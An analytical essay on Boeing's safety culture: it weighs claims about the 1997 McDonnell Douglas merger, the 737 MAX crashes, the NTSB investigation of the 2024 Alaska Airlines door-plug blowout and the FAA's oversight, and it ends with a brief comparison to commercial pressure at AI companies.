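# Boeing's safety culture, the 2024 door-plug blowout and the comparison with AI companies

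## Boeing before and after the 1997 merger

Boeing, the largest American maker of airliners, merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Critics say that it then began to put financial results ahead of engineering, and that this led to two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX and the loss of a fuselage panel in flight in January 2024. Some writers on artificial intelligence see the same pattern at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The comparison is informative about AI only if the critics' account of Boeing is true, and some parts of that account are much better supported than others.

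Safety culture means the shared practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety against cost and schedule. In early 2025 Boeing's chief executive tried to change the company's culture by asking every employee to live by a new list of values. In *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2025) objects that a culture is more than the sum of its members' values. He considers a company committed to quality when it employs enough people to check the work, has them answer to an executive in charge of quality instead of a local business manager, and rewards good work. Outsiders can examine such arrangements much more easily than they can examine values.

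In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, oversees their makers and can ground an aircraft type. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, which take effect only if the FAA, Congress or a manufacturer acts on them. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA divided a positive safety culture into five components, including a reporting culture and a learning culture. The panel called Boeing's implementation of the five "inadequate and confusing", according to *How Boeing’s organisational failures contributed to 737 MAX crashes* (2024), an article from AIHS, an Australian institute for safety professionals.

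### The claim of decline

By the mid-1990s McDonnell Douglas had a strong military business, but few airlines wanted its airliners. Staff of the FTC, the federal competition authority, interviewed more than forty airlines in 1997 and learned that the vast majority would no longer consider McDonnell Douglas jets. For decades the company had invested far less than its competitors in new models, factories and research. Boeing stood to gain mainly in defence. According to The Seattle Times' *Mcdonnell Douglas*, published in August 1997 just before the companies began joint operations, US military spending on new equipment had fallen 58 percent from its 1987 peak, and arms makers were combining to survive. The $16 billion deal joined the world's largest maker of commercial jets to its largest maker of military aircraft.

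Boeing was the buyer, and its chief executive, Phil Condit, kept his post. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas since 1994, became president and chief operating officer, and several of his former colleagues took powerful jobs. The journalist Jerry Useem (2000), in *Boeing VS. Boeing*, recorded a Seattle joke of the time that "McDonnell Douglas bought Boeing with Boeing's money". Stonecipher pressed managers to be tougher with the workforce, and Boeing adopted the slogan "Less family, more team". He demanded that accountants close the books within ten days of each quarter's end instead of three weeks. A new finance chief from General Motors taught managers to think in terms of return on assets. By the time Stonecipher retired in 2002, he was collecting daily cash-flow reports, according to The Seattle Times' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002), and investors were sorry to see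 him go.

Stonecipher came back as chief executive the following year. In 2004, he responded to accusations that he had changed Boeing's culture by saying that this had been the intent, so that it would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Critics have quoted the remark ever since. According to *Rough Landings* (Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues, 2010), he added that Boeing was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money. The remark is good evidence that he meant to change the company's priorities, but not of how the change affected the safety of its aircraft.

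Critics next point to the move of Boeing's headquarters. Condit announced in March 2001 that the head office would leave Seattle, Boeing's home since 1916, and the new one opened in Chicago on 4 September, as Starner and Arend reported in *Behind Boeing's Flight Plan* (2001). The move put top executives about 1,700 miles from the engineers who designed the airliners. It had a business case, since by then nearly 40 percent of Boeing's sales came from defence and space.

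Boeing then outsourced work on the 787, a long-range airliner it launched in 2003. According to the Northwest Labor Press (2011), suppliers took on development and capital investment as well as manufacturing, and Japanese firms got the wing work, which Boeing had long treated as a core skill. The programme ran years late. Greenberg and colleagues write that employees had warned early on that Boeing was giving away too much of the aircraft, and that a culture of "fear, distrust and silence" kept such knowledge from senior managers.

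Boeing also spent heavily on share buybacks, in which a company passes money to shareholders by buying its own shares. In *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline*, the business historian Charles McMillan puts Boeing's total at more than $43 billion since 2009, with the pace rising from 2013. He cites a figure from the journalist Peter Robison that buybacks used almost 80 percent of the company's free cash between 2013 and 2018. Critics argue that Boeing could have spent the money on research or a new aircraft. But many other companies were also buying back shares. McMillan notes that American companies as a whole began to spend more on buybacks than on dividends in 1997, the year of the merger.

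### The 737 MAX

In late 2010 Airbus, Boeing's European rival, began offering the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle airliner with new, more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing responded in 2011 by modifying the 737 again instead of designing a replacement. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

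The new engines were larger and made the aircraft less stable in some critical situations. Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, grew too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed and indicated a steep angle in normal flight, MCAS pushed the nose down anyway, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. According to AIN (2020), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's engineers accepted a single sensor because the company's safety analysis had not rated an MCAS failure as catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS considerably more power to lower the nose. FAA flight-test staff knew of that change, but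 key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly if MCAS activated without cause. In a 2012 simulator test of that situation, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the outcome as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House committee's staff found the test result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but found no evidence that the company had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

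Money affected what pilots were told about the 737 MAX. Under a December 2011 contract, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount would total at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest used all its options. The programme's chief engineer called avoiding simulator training a "design objective", and Boeing recognised early that adding MCAS put that objective at risk. In March 2017, the month the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote to colleagues about a simulator requirement: "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

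Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after take-off, and killed all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, and killed 157. The two crashes killed 346 people, not counting a diver who died in the search for the Lion Air victims. The House committee's staff blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the five main factors the staff found. The staff worked for the Democratic majority, and the committee's Republicans called the findings "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the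 evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

The criminal case was narrower. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer prosecution for three years. That term had two days left when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX on 5 January 2024, as the families' lawyer recounts on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper anti-fraud programme. Fortune (2025) reported that a year later the department agreed not to prosecute, and in return Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the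 families and better safety and quality measures.

Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He disagreed that the deal served the public interest but had no power to block it, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). The families appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. In May the court refused to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors may bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement. No jury has heard the evidence, and even a conviction would have settled only whether two employees deceived a regulator, not what effect the merger had.

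### Interviews, surveys and histories

Robison, a Bloomberg reporter, made the best-known case that Boeing's culture declined in his book *Flying Blind*. He spent hundreds of hours interviewing Boeing engineers, and told the audience at a 2022 conference that anyone looking at the MAX has to look at "the DNA that started with that merger". The journalist Jennifer Haupt (2022), in *Lessons of Boeing’s Cultural Decline*, reports some of his details. One engineer's evaluation stated that ideas are measured in dollars, and another engineer had personal targets for reducing costs. Such details are better evidence than general complaints about culture. But after two disasters, people tend to remember the signs that pointed to them, and many of these engineers had been in open conflict with management.

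Useem wrote his article in 2000, eighteen years before the first crash. He heard a Boeing insider describe the merged company as "the Boy Scouts vs. the mercenaries". Robison quotes an engineer from the time of that year's strike who similarly contrasted McDonnell Douglas's "hunter-killer assassins" with Boeing's boy scouts, so the engineers did not invent the clash of cultures after the MAX. In 2000, however, they feared that Boeing would no longer dare to launch new aircraft. The management writer Jim Collins told Useem that Boeing was "doomed to mediocrity" if McDonnell Douglas's ethos took over, which is a forecast of dull aeroplanes and lost sales rather than fatal design errors.

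The surveys are better evidence of change, since they began before the merger took effect. Edward Greenberg, Leon Grunberg and two colleagues first surveyed 3,500 Boeing employees in 1996, from senior managers to assembly-line workers, according to Cascade PBS's *Survivor's guilt at Boeing* (2009). *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects* (Grunberg, Moore and colleagues, 2008) followed 525 white- and blue-collar workers, surveying them four times over ten years. Their satisfaction and commitment fell sharply and their stress rose. The researchers called the old company "somewhat bloated", and Grunberg told the Northwest Labor Press that Boeing had become more efficient even as morale collapsed. A minority of workers liked the new Boeing, and morale recovered for a while after 2003, when employees had the 787 to build.

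The surveys are limited evidence about safety because they measured how employees felt, and an unhappy engineer may still check a drawing carefully. The researchers also had no similar company without a merger to compare with Boeing, and the same decade brought repeated layoffs and the slump in air travel after September 2001, either of which would lower morale. The last round of these surveys was in 2006, five years before the MAX programme began. In 2013 the researchers sent a new questionnaire to more than 30,000 machinists, engineers and technicians to find out whether the anger of the late 1990s had lasted (KNKX, 2013).

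McMillan's history adds figures on how Boeing spent its cash, which don't rely on the word of an aggrieved employee. It does not connect a particular buyback to a particular engineering decision. It is also less independent of the other accounts than it looks, since McMillan cites Useem, borrows from Robison and opens with the same Collins quotation that Useem had printed. *Toxic marriage*, a business-school case by O'Brien, Licht and Pahl (2024), retells the story of Boeing's decline from published sources. Fewer people have therefore found independent evidence for this account than the number of books and articles that agree with it suggests.

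Hopkins, who has spent his career studying industrial disasters such as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, makes the most careful version of the claim. In *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety* (2025), he argues that a shift in the late twentieth century towards shareholder returns, at the expense of passenger safety, culminated in the two crashes. He blames incentives that McDonnell Douglas may have brought to Boeing, but his argument doesn't depend on where they came from.

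### Other explanations

Boeing was in trouble before the 1997 merger. It tracked parts with a manual numbering system from the Second World War, and about 30 percent of its drawings carried a wrong number, by Useem's account. Changing one part of a 737's landing gear meant renumbering 464 pages. A project to replace the system began in 1994 and soon fell behind. Ron Woodard, the Boeing executive in charge of airliners, cut prices in pursuit of 67 percent of the market and tried to double production. In October 1997, two months after the merger closed, the company had to stop its 737 and 747 lines for 25 days, and it went on to report its first annual loss in half a century. The causes of the shutdown predated the merger and included a reckless schedule set by a Boeing executive. This is evidence against the view that Boeing was an engineers' company that ignored commercial targets until outsiders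 arrived.

Outsiders did not impose the new course either. Condit was a Boeing engineer who had led the development of the 777. He chose Stonecipher to balance his own habit of abstraction and told Useem, "I don't believe I could have done it without someone like Harry". He picked the new headquarters, and The Daily Herald's *Condit’s mission to transform Boeing hits some turbulence* shows that he was still defending the strategy as his own in 2001. Alan Mulally, another Boeing engineer, adopted the weekly financial charts with delight. If Boeing's own people wanted the change, the merger may have contributed little beyond bringing in Stonecipher to carry it out. That weakens the "reverse takeover" account but not Hopkins's argument about shareholders.

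Competition from Airbus is a third explanation. Airbus outsold Boeing in 1999 and had become the market leader by the time Stonecipher returned, when some analysts already worried that he cared more about immediate profits than about new aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some Hail, Some Fear Return of Boeing Ex-Exec*. Competition largely explains why Boeing hurried and why it reused an old design. Airbus had reused one too, since the A320neo was an old airframe with new engines. Competition explains much less about why MCAS relied on one sensor, or why the simulator result stayed inside the company.

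The pandemic cannot explain the two crashes, because both happened before it. Boeing shed thousands of experienced workers in 2020, when airlines stopped buying planes, and that loss is a plausible cause of the factory error behind the door-plug blowout.

To show that the merger harmed Boeing's safety culture, critics would need records of safety practice from before and after 1997: how many inspectors Boeing employed for each aircraft, how many defects turned up after delivery, and how often an engineer's objection changed a design. If those figures worsened after the merger, and worsened more than at Airbus, the critics would have a strong case. If the decline began with Woodard's production drive, they would have to date it from then instead. Comparisons within Boeing would also help, for instance between programmes that McDonnell Douglas managers ran and those they did not. None of the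 histories or surveys makes such comparisons. For the MAX, documents link the Southwest contract to the training target, and that target to the treatment of MCAS. This evidence would be hard to explain away. For the fourteen years between the merger and the launch of the MAX, the critics have Stonecipher's stated intention, falling morale and engineers' memories.

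## How an airliner left the factory without four bolts

The door-plug blowout is much better documented than the change in Boeing's priorities. The NTSB spent nearly eighteen months investigating it. Investigators examined the recovered plug in a laboratory, compared factory records with text messages, photographs and timecards, and held a two-day public hearing. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) presents the findings.

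The aircraft was a 737-9, a version of the MAX with an extra opening on each side of the fuselage behind the wing. Alaska Airlines' seating layout did not require emergency exits there, so its aircraft had door plugs, which weigh less. From the cabin, a plug looks like any other section of wall with a window. Twelve fittings along its sides sit behind pads on the fuselage frame, and the pads stop the plug from moving outward. To open it, a mechanic lifts it clear of the pads and tilts the top out. Four bolts prevent it from rising. Boeing's engineers later calculated that either lower bolt alone, or the two upper bolts together, would have held the plug in place.

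### In the factory

Spirit AeroSystems, which makes 737 fuselages in Wichita, Kansas, installed the plug with all four bolts. The fuselage reached Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, on 31 August 2023. The next day Boeing workers found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the left plug. A Spirit supplier had installed them, so Spirit's contractors at Renton had to replace them.

On 6 September a Spirit mechanic recorded the job as done. Boeing's inspectors found the rivets "just painted over" and reopened the job. According to Spirit, the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another he was working on. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing rejected that on 11 September. Up to this point Boeing's quality control was working. But the aircraft kept moving down the production line while the two companies disagreed, and workers fitted insulation, wall panels and seats everywhere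 except around the plug.

Spirit's mechanics could not reach the rivets until someone opened the plug, and only Boeing employees had permission to do that. Staff twice referred the request to more senior managers. On 17 September someone wrote in Boeing's tracking system, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." This meant a removal record, which Boeing required whenever a worker disturbed a finished part of an aircraft. A manager decided that the job would have to wait until the door specialists returned during the week. At seven the next morning, someone logged that a mechanic was opening the door. The plug was open by mid-morning, and nobody had written a removal record.

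Boeing's door team had 24 members, who worked the first shift from Monday to Friday. The one who usually opened plugs had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors and was on leave on 18 and 19 September. The team lead on duty had never opened a plug. He said he told his manager that the job needed special tools, which he did not have. The plug was still open shortly after five in the afternoon on 19 September. Someone closed it within the next hour and a half, during the second shift, when no door specialist was at work. At about 6.39 that evening, a Boeing employee sent colleagues a photograph while they were discussing how to restore the interior. It shows the closed plug and three of the four bolt positions, all empty.

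The NTSB never found out who opened or closed the plug. Everyone it questioned denied knowing, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days. In June 2024 Boeing's head of quality told reporters that the crew who prepare aircraft to leave the factory had closed the plug. The NTSB had not authorised this briefing and stopped sharing its evidence with Boeing in response. At the hearing that August, she agreed that the interviews had not identified anyone.

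### Why nobody inspected the plug

A removal record cancelled the earlier approval of the removed part, listed the steps for putting it back, and specified which mechanics and inspectors had to sign for each step. No one created this record for the plug, so Boeing's system still showed the plug as complete, rather than as an unfinished job with bolts to install and a final inspection to pass.

The rivet repair had its own paperwork, which listed only the rivets. On 20 September an inspector gave final approval to the job during which workers had first found the damage. She told the NTSB that this meant checking that colleagues had signed for each step, not looking at the aircraft. The signatures were in order, and wall panels already covered the plug. Boeing had several layers of checks, but its staff used the same paperwork to decide what to check, so one omission was enough to make them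 all fail.

Boeing had one other chance to find the fault. When workers cannot finish a job, they apply what Boeing calls a short stamp to show which part is done. The stamp on this job did not make clear what remained. Had workers applied it correctly, someone would have had to check the area again for defects such as open holes, and might have noticed the missing bolts. In a statement attached to the report, Michael Graham, a member of the NTSB's board, doubted that proper paperwork on this one aircraft would have solved the problem. He was sceptical that Boeing's systems could have caught errors of this kind or prevented a similar accident.

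Boeing's records list 62 occasions since 2018 when workers opened or removed a plug, on 28 aircraft, each with a removal record. This is limited reassurance, because the count omits any removal that nobody recorded. Inspections after the accident are better evidence, because every 737-9 that airlines inspected had all four bolts in each plug. Missing bolts were therefore very rare, even though Boeing often had trouble with removal records.

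### The flight

Alaska Airlines took delivery on 31 October 2023, and the aircraft made 154 flights before the plug came off. The plug stayed in place at first because it fitted tightly. When investigators took the bolts out of the undamaged plug on the other side, they needed more than 150 pounds of force to lift it. But vibration and flexing in flight worked the left plug upward by fractions of an inch, leaving parallel lines of dirt and petroleum jelly near its seal. The gap beneath it would have widened by about half an inch at most, too little for a pilot to notice from the ground. A cabin-pressure warning light had come on during four earlier flights, two of them in the two days before the blowout. The NTSB put this down to a faulty microchip and found no evidence that the plug was involved.

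Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, at about 5.07 pm on 5 January 2024 with 177 people aboard. Less than six minutes later, as it climbed through about 14,830 feet, the door plug broke away. The sudden loss of pressure threw the cockpit door open, and it hit a flight attendant. Boeing had designed the cockpit door to open in such an emergency, but neither the pilots nor the cabin crew knew that. They could barely talk to each other over the noise. Two flight attendants saw five empty seats beside the hole and believed that passengers had gone through it, but the two seats nearest the hole had been vacant from the start, and three passengers in the row ahead had moved. The rushing air had pulled the shirt off one of them, a 15-year-old boy.

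The pilots landed back at Portland about fourteen minutes after the plug separated. Seven passengers and one flight attendant had minor injuries. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called it "nothing short of a miracle" that nobody died or suffered serious physical injury, and she credited the crew. The altitude also helped. Higher up, the pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air would have been greater, and the three small children on adults' laps would have been in more danger.

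### What Boeing and the FAA already knew

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal process consistently. It named as a contributing factor the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning, which had not ensured that Boeing fixed repeated problems with that process.

Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and linked to several other instructions. It gave more detail on when a worker did not need a removal record than on when one was necessary. Boeing substantially revised it eleven times between 2013 and 2023, and Boeing executives told investigators that it was complex. From 2018 to 2023 the instruction came up in 16 regulatory cases across Boeing's factories. Boeing had reported nine of them itself, including one in which a wing panel came off in flight. Between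 2020 and 2023 Boeing sent staff twelve alerts about removals, including a reminder on 24 July 2023 to document them. Eight weeks after that reminder, someone opened the door plug without documenting it.

New members of the door team trained by watching colleagues, and Boeing kept no list of the tasks they had to master. The workforce had also become much less experienced. Boeing cut production and stopped hiring after the two MAX crashes, lost many older employees in the pandemic, and from 2022 hired quickly to raise output again. The manager of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30 percent within a decade. Many of the new employees had never worked in manufacturing. Boeing did not assess the risk of this loss of experience, although by early 2023 experienced workers were reporting that the newcomers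 needed more training.

In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals, which was still under way when the plug came off. The assessment was part of Boeing's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. Boeing had agreed to create such a system in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, but had not fully extended it to the 737 production line. None of the fifteen production-line staff the NTSB asked could say what a safety management system was.

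The FAA had accepted each of Boeing's attempts to correct the removal process. Some of its inspectors knew that the problem kept returning, but the agency was poorly organised to act on what they knew. It normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case. It used a risk-scoring tool to decide how many audits each factory needed, but the NTSB could not establish whether or how earlier violations affected the score. Renton's production volume, number of models and use of outside suppliers were enough to put it in the highest risk category, whatever inspectors had found there. Five inspectors covered the 737 programme. J. Todd Inman, another member of the NTSB's board, complained that the FAA had too few inspectors to cover every shift.

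The Transportation Department's inspector general came to similar conclusions in October 2024, after members of Congress requested an audit of the FAA because of manufacturing problems on the 737 and 787. According to the NTSB's summary, the inspector general found weaknesses in how the FAA planned and managed audits and in its ability to spot repeated production problems. The FAA replied with a list of improvements, the last of them due in March 2028. The two investigations are not wholly independent, since the inspector general's staff also reviewed NTSB work, but the audit began in July 2022, eighteen months before the blowout.

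### The 2024 audit

After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing 737 MAX production at Boeing and Spirit. The New York Times, which had seen a slide presentation of the results, reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed 7 of 13. Each product audit checks whether one piece of production work follows the approved process. The Times also reported that the FAA counted 97 alleged breaches at Boeing. The FAA said publicly that it had found problems in how Boeing controlled manufacturing, handled and stored parts, and controlled products.

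The 37 percent failure rate is hard to interpret without an earlier rate to compare it with. The closest figures are the NTSB's for the year to September 2023, though they don't include how many audits Boeing failed. In that year FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton, 53 of them product audits, and recorded 68 alleged breaches. That is about 0.9 per audit, compared with 1.1 in the six-week audit after the accident. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure mixes different kinds of audit and inspectors probably looked harder after the blowout, but it gives little reason to think that the factory had suddenly become worse. The 2024 audit is good evidence that workers often departed from approved processes, but it can't show when this began or whether Boeing was worse than other manufacturers.

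The instruction on removals was not mentioned in any of the 68 alleged breaches. The FAA was finding many faults at Renton before the accident, but in its audits that year it missed a problem already recorded in its enforcement files.

### FAA controls since the accident

The day after the blowout, the FAA grounded 737-9s with door plugs until airlines had inspected them. The order covered 171 aircraft, and airlines had inspected nearly all of them by the end of January. The FAA also capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had been building about 30 to 38 of all 737 types a month, so the cap did not force it to build fewer. The agency put more inspectors in the factories at Renton and Wichita and set out to hire at least fifteen more.

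The FAA has since relaxed some of these controls, including the production limit, which it raised to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025. By mid-2026 Boeing was testing a rate of 47, though its chief executive was cautious about going to 52, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*. Boeing has also opened another 737 assembly line at Everett, north of Seattle. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that the FAA had added the 737 to the plant's production certificate. In late November Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could speed up production and deliver aircraft from the new line. In October the FAA had approved the largest MAX, the 737-10, after long safety reviews, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026).

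Boeing also regained the authority, lost after the MAX crashes, to issue airworthiness certificates. Every new aircraft needs one to confirm that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Letting Boeing issue them is a form of delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's employees do certification work for the FAA. In July 2026 the FAA said that Boeing could again do this for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The FAA had been issuing the MAX certificates itself since 2019, so this outside check was in place when Boeing delivered the Alaska aircraft, but it did not reveal the missing bolts either.

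Boeing has changed how it works at Renton. In June 2024 it revised the instruction on removals, and only employees with extra training can now start a removal record. New members of the door team must perform each task ten times under supervision. An aircraft with important work unfinished can move to the next position only after staff have assessed the risk and planned for it. Boeing and the FAA also chose six measures of the factory's health, such as hours of rework per aircraft and the amount of unfinished work when an aircraft leaves the factory. In 2025 Homendy asked how either knew these were the right measures for safety.

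A redesigned plug would rely less on paperwork. Two extra devices would stop the plug from rising even without its bolts, and workers could not fit the wall panel until they had engaged both devices. Cords would keep loose bolts hanging in view. In May 2025 Boeing told the NTSB that the design was ready but not yet certified, and that it would probably go into new aircraft in 2026. It is unclear whether Boeing has met that date. New aircraft have had an additional bolt inspection since November 2024. The NTSB made 19 new recommendations, including that the FAA require the new design on aircraft already in service once the design is certified, keep its enforcement records for longer than five years, and appoint an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

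### What the investigation did not establish

The NTSB showed that Boeing's process for recording the removal of parts was defective, that Boeing and the FAA had known of problems with it for years, and that their remedies had failed. Neither its 35 findings nor its statement of probable cause mentions the 1997 merger, so the investigation did not establish that the merger was to blame.

Investigators could not assess Boeing's safety culture as it was when the error occurred. They had planned to survey employees from 1 October 2024, but Boeing's machinists went on strike about two weeks earlier and stayed out for seven weeks. By December the NTSB judged that answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023, and it dropped the survey. That left a small number of interviews, in which several production workers mentioned pressure to meet deadlines. Most did not consider it excessive,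 and none reported pressure to do work beyond their abilities. A few feared reprisals if they raised concerns, and an expert panel had heard similar worries elsewhere in the company. The NTSB concluded that it could not say whether harmful pressure existed on the production line.

The dates give the critics little support. The removal problems that the NTSB documented go back to 2013, sixteen years after the merger. Nobody has shown that Boeing recorded removals more reliably in 1996, before the merger, and this is harder to check because the FAA destroys old enforcement records. The loss of experienced workers is more recent. If the critics are right that Boeing's priorities led to the MAX crashes, those priorities also contributed indirectly to the inexperience at Renton, through the production cut that followed the crashes. But that argument relies on the evidence about the MAX and provides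 no independent support for the critics' view.

Outsourcing offers a more direct connection. Boeing owned the Wichita fuselage plant until 2005, when it sold the business that became Spirit, and critics count the sale among the financial decisions that weakened the company. The split helps explain why the two companies spent more than two weeks disputing five rivets. It doesn't explain the missing bolts, because they were in place when the fuselage arrived from Wichita and Boeing's own employees removed them.

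## Commercial pressure and staff warnings at Boeing and at AI companies

The NTSB gave up its survey of Boeing's factory workers, but a panel of outside experts had already questioned employees across the company's airliner business. Congress ordered the panel's review in 2020 in response to the MAX crashes. The panel first met in March 2023, ten months before the door-plug blowout, and reported seven weeks after the blowout. Its task was to judge Boeing's safety culture and the company's handling of delegated certification, not to investigate accidents.

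### The expert panel

The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions. It also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees ranging from line workers to a board member. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* lists the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA agreed with every recommendation, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

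The panel described a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company. Boeing had started safety programmes after the crashes, but many employees did not know what the programmes were for. The panel asked for evidence that Boeing put safety above all other priorities, but the evidence it received did not match the company's descriptions.

One finding was that Boeing had detailed procedures for assessing the risks of decisions about its products, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety. A manager could therefore agree a contract or raise a production target without anyone having to ask whether it made an accident more likely.

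The panel also found fear of retaliation. Some staff hesitated to report safety concerns because the managers who might investigate their reports also decided their pay, promotion and discipline. Boeing employees who certify work for the FAA were especially exposed, because their decisions can cost their employer money. Some said their bosses treated them differently, or gave them new assignments they had not asked for, after they raised concerns about interference. Boeing had moved these employees into a separate reporting structure. The panel considered this an improvement, but noted that managers could still punish them through salaries and furlough rankings.

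The panel found that some workers were reluctant to report problems and that many did not know which reporting system to use. It did not accuse workers of covering up quality problems, although the headline of Koenig (2024), which begins *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report*, states that it did.

The interviews are better evidence about safety than the earlier surveys of morale, because the panel asked specifically about safety and reporting. But the panel did not publish how many people feared retaliation. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. The panel examined only the period from 2009 onward, so its findings can't show whether Boeing's employees spoke more freely before the merger.

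### Speak Up and the design of reporting systems

Boeing launched a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019. Employees told the panel they doubted its anonymity and would rather go to their manager. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard.

Use of Speak Up rose sharply after the blowout. Reports were up 500 percent on a year earlier in the first quarter of 2024, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Number of Boeing Workers Reporting Safety Concerns Skyrockets in 2024* (2024), and up 220 percent for the whole year, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Boeing has since said that reporting nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. The annual figures imply that most of this growth came in 2024 and that reports rose by less than 25 percent in 2025.

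Boeing attributes the rise in employee reports to growing trust. But Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* notes that the company did not disclose the number of reports, and suggests that the blowout contributed to the increase. Employees may also have had more problems to report.

A survey of the employees who certify work for the FAA is more useful, because they answered a comparable question in successive years. In 2022, 13.9 percent reported interference in the previous twelve months. The figure fell to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024, which is encouraging, though some employees still reported interference. An outside company ran the survey with FAA oversight. In 2024, more than 900 Boeing employees received it and two-thirds replied.

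Hopkins thinks a company should not aim for more reports, because too many will overwhelm the people who have to read them. He would judge a report by whether it identifies something that could cause serious harm. In the system he proposes, each written report goes automatically to the employee's supervisor, a more senior manager and a corporate safety centre whose head answers to the chief executive. The supervisor has to reply, and everyone who received the report sees the reply. Every three months, each site gives at least $1,000 to the employee who wrote the most useful report.

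This is his alternative to Boeing's new list of values. He cites the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, who held that nobody can reliably change adults' values in a planned way, but that structures and systems can change their shared practices. He bases the reporting system on research into organisations that run dangerous technologies with unusually few accidents. He gives no before-and-after results from a company that adopted it.

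Boeing has made some changes of this kind. It no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who made it, and employees can now track their reports. Hopkins would go further and guarantee that the company will not punish the person who makes a report or anyone named in it. The panel instead endorsed a "just culture", which Hopkins describes as one where the company keeps the right to discipline people in some circumstances. His guarantee would probably lead employees to report more problems, but it would also protect a reckless worker whom a colleague had reported.

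### The comparison with AI

Critics of AI companies also point to incentives. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) accepts that AI executives probably mean what they say about safety, but argues that they are tempted to take shortcuts as a launch date approaches, and that a shortcut meant as a one-time exception can become a habit. The article's only evidence from inside an AI company is one researcher's resignation statement.

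The article also gets two facts about Boeing wrong. It calls MCAS an autopilot, but MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand. This mistake makes it sound as if an autonomous machine went out of control, when MCAS was simple software that did what its designers had specified. The article also says Boeing had just pleaded guilty to fraud, but Boeing had only agreed to do so.

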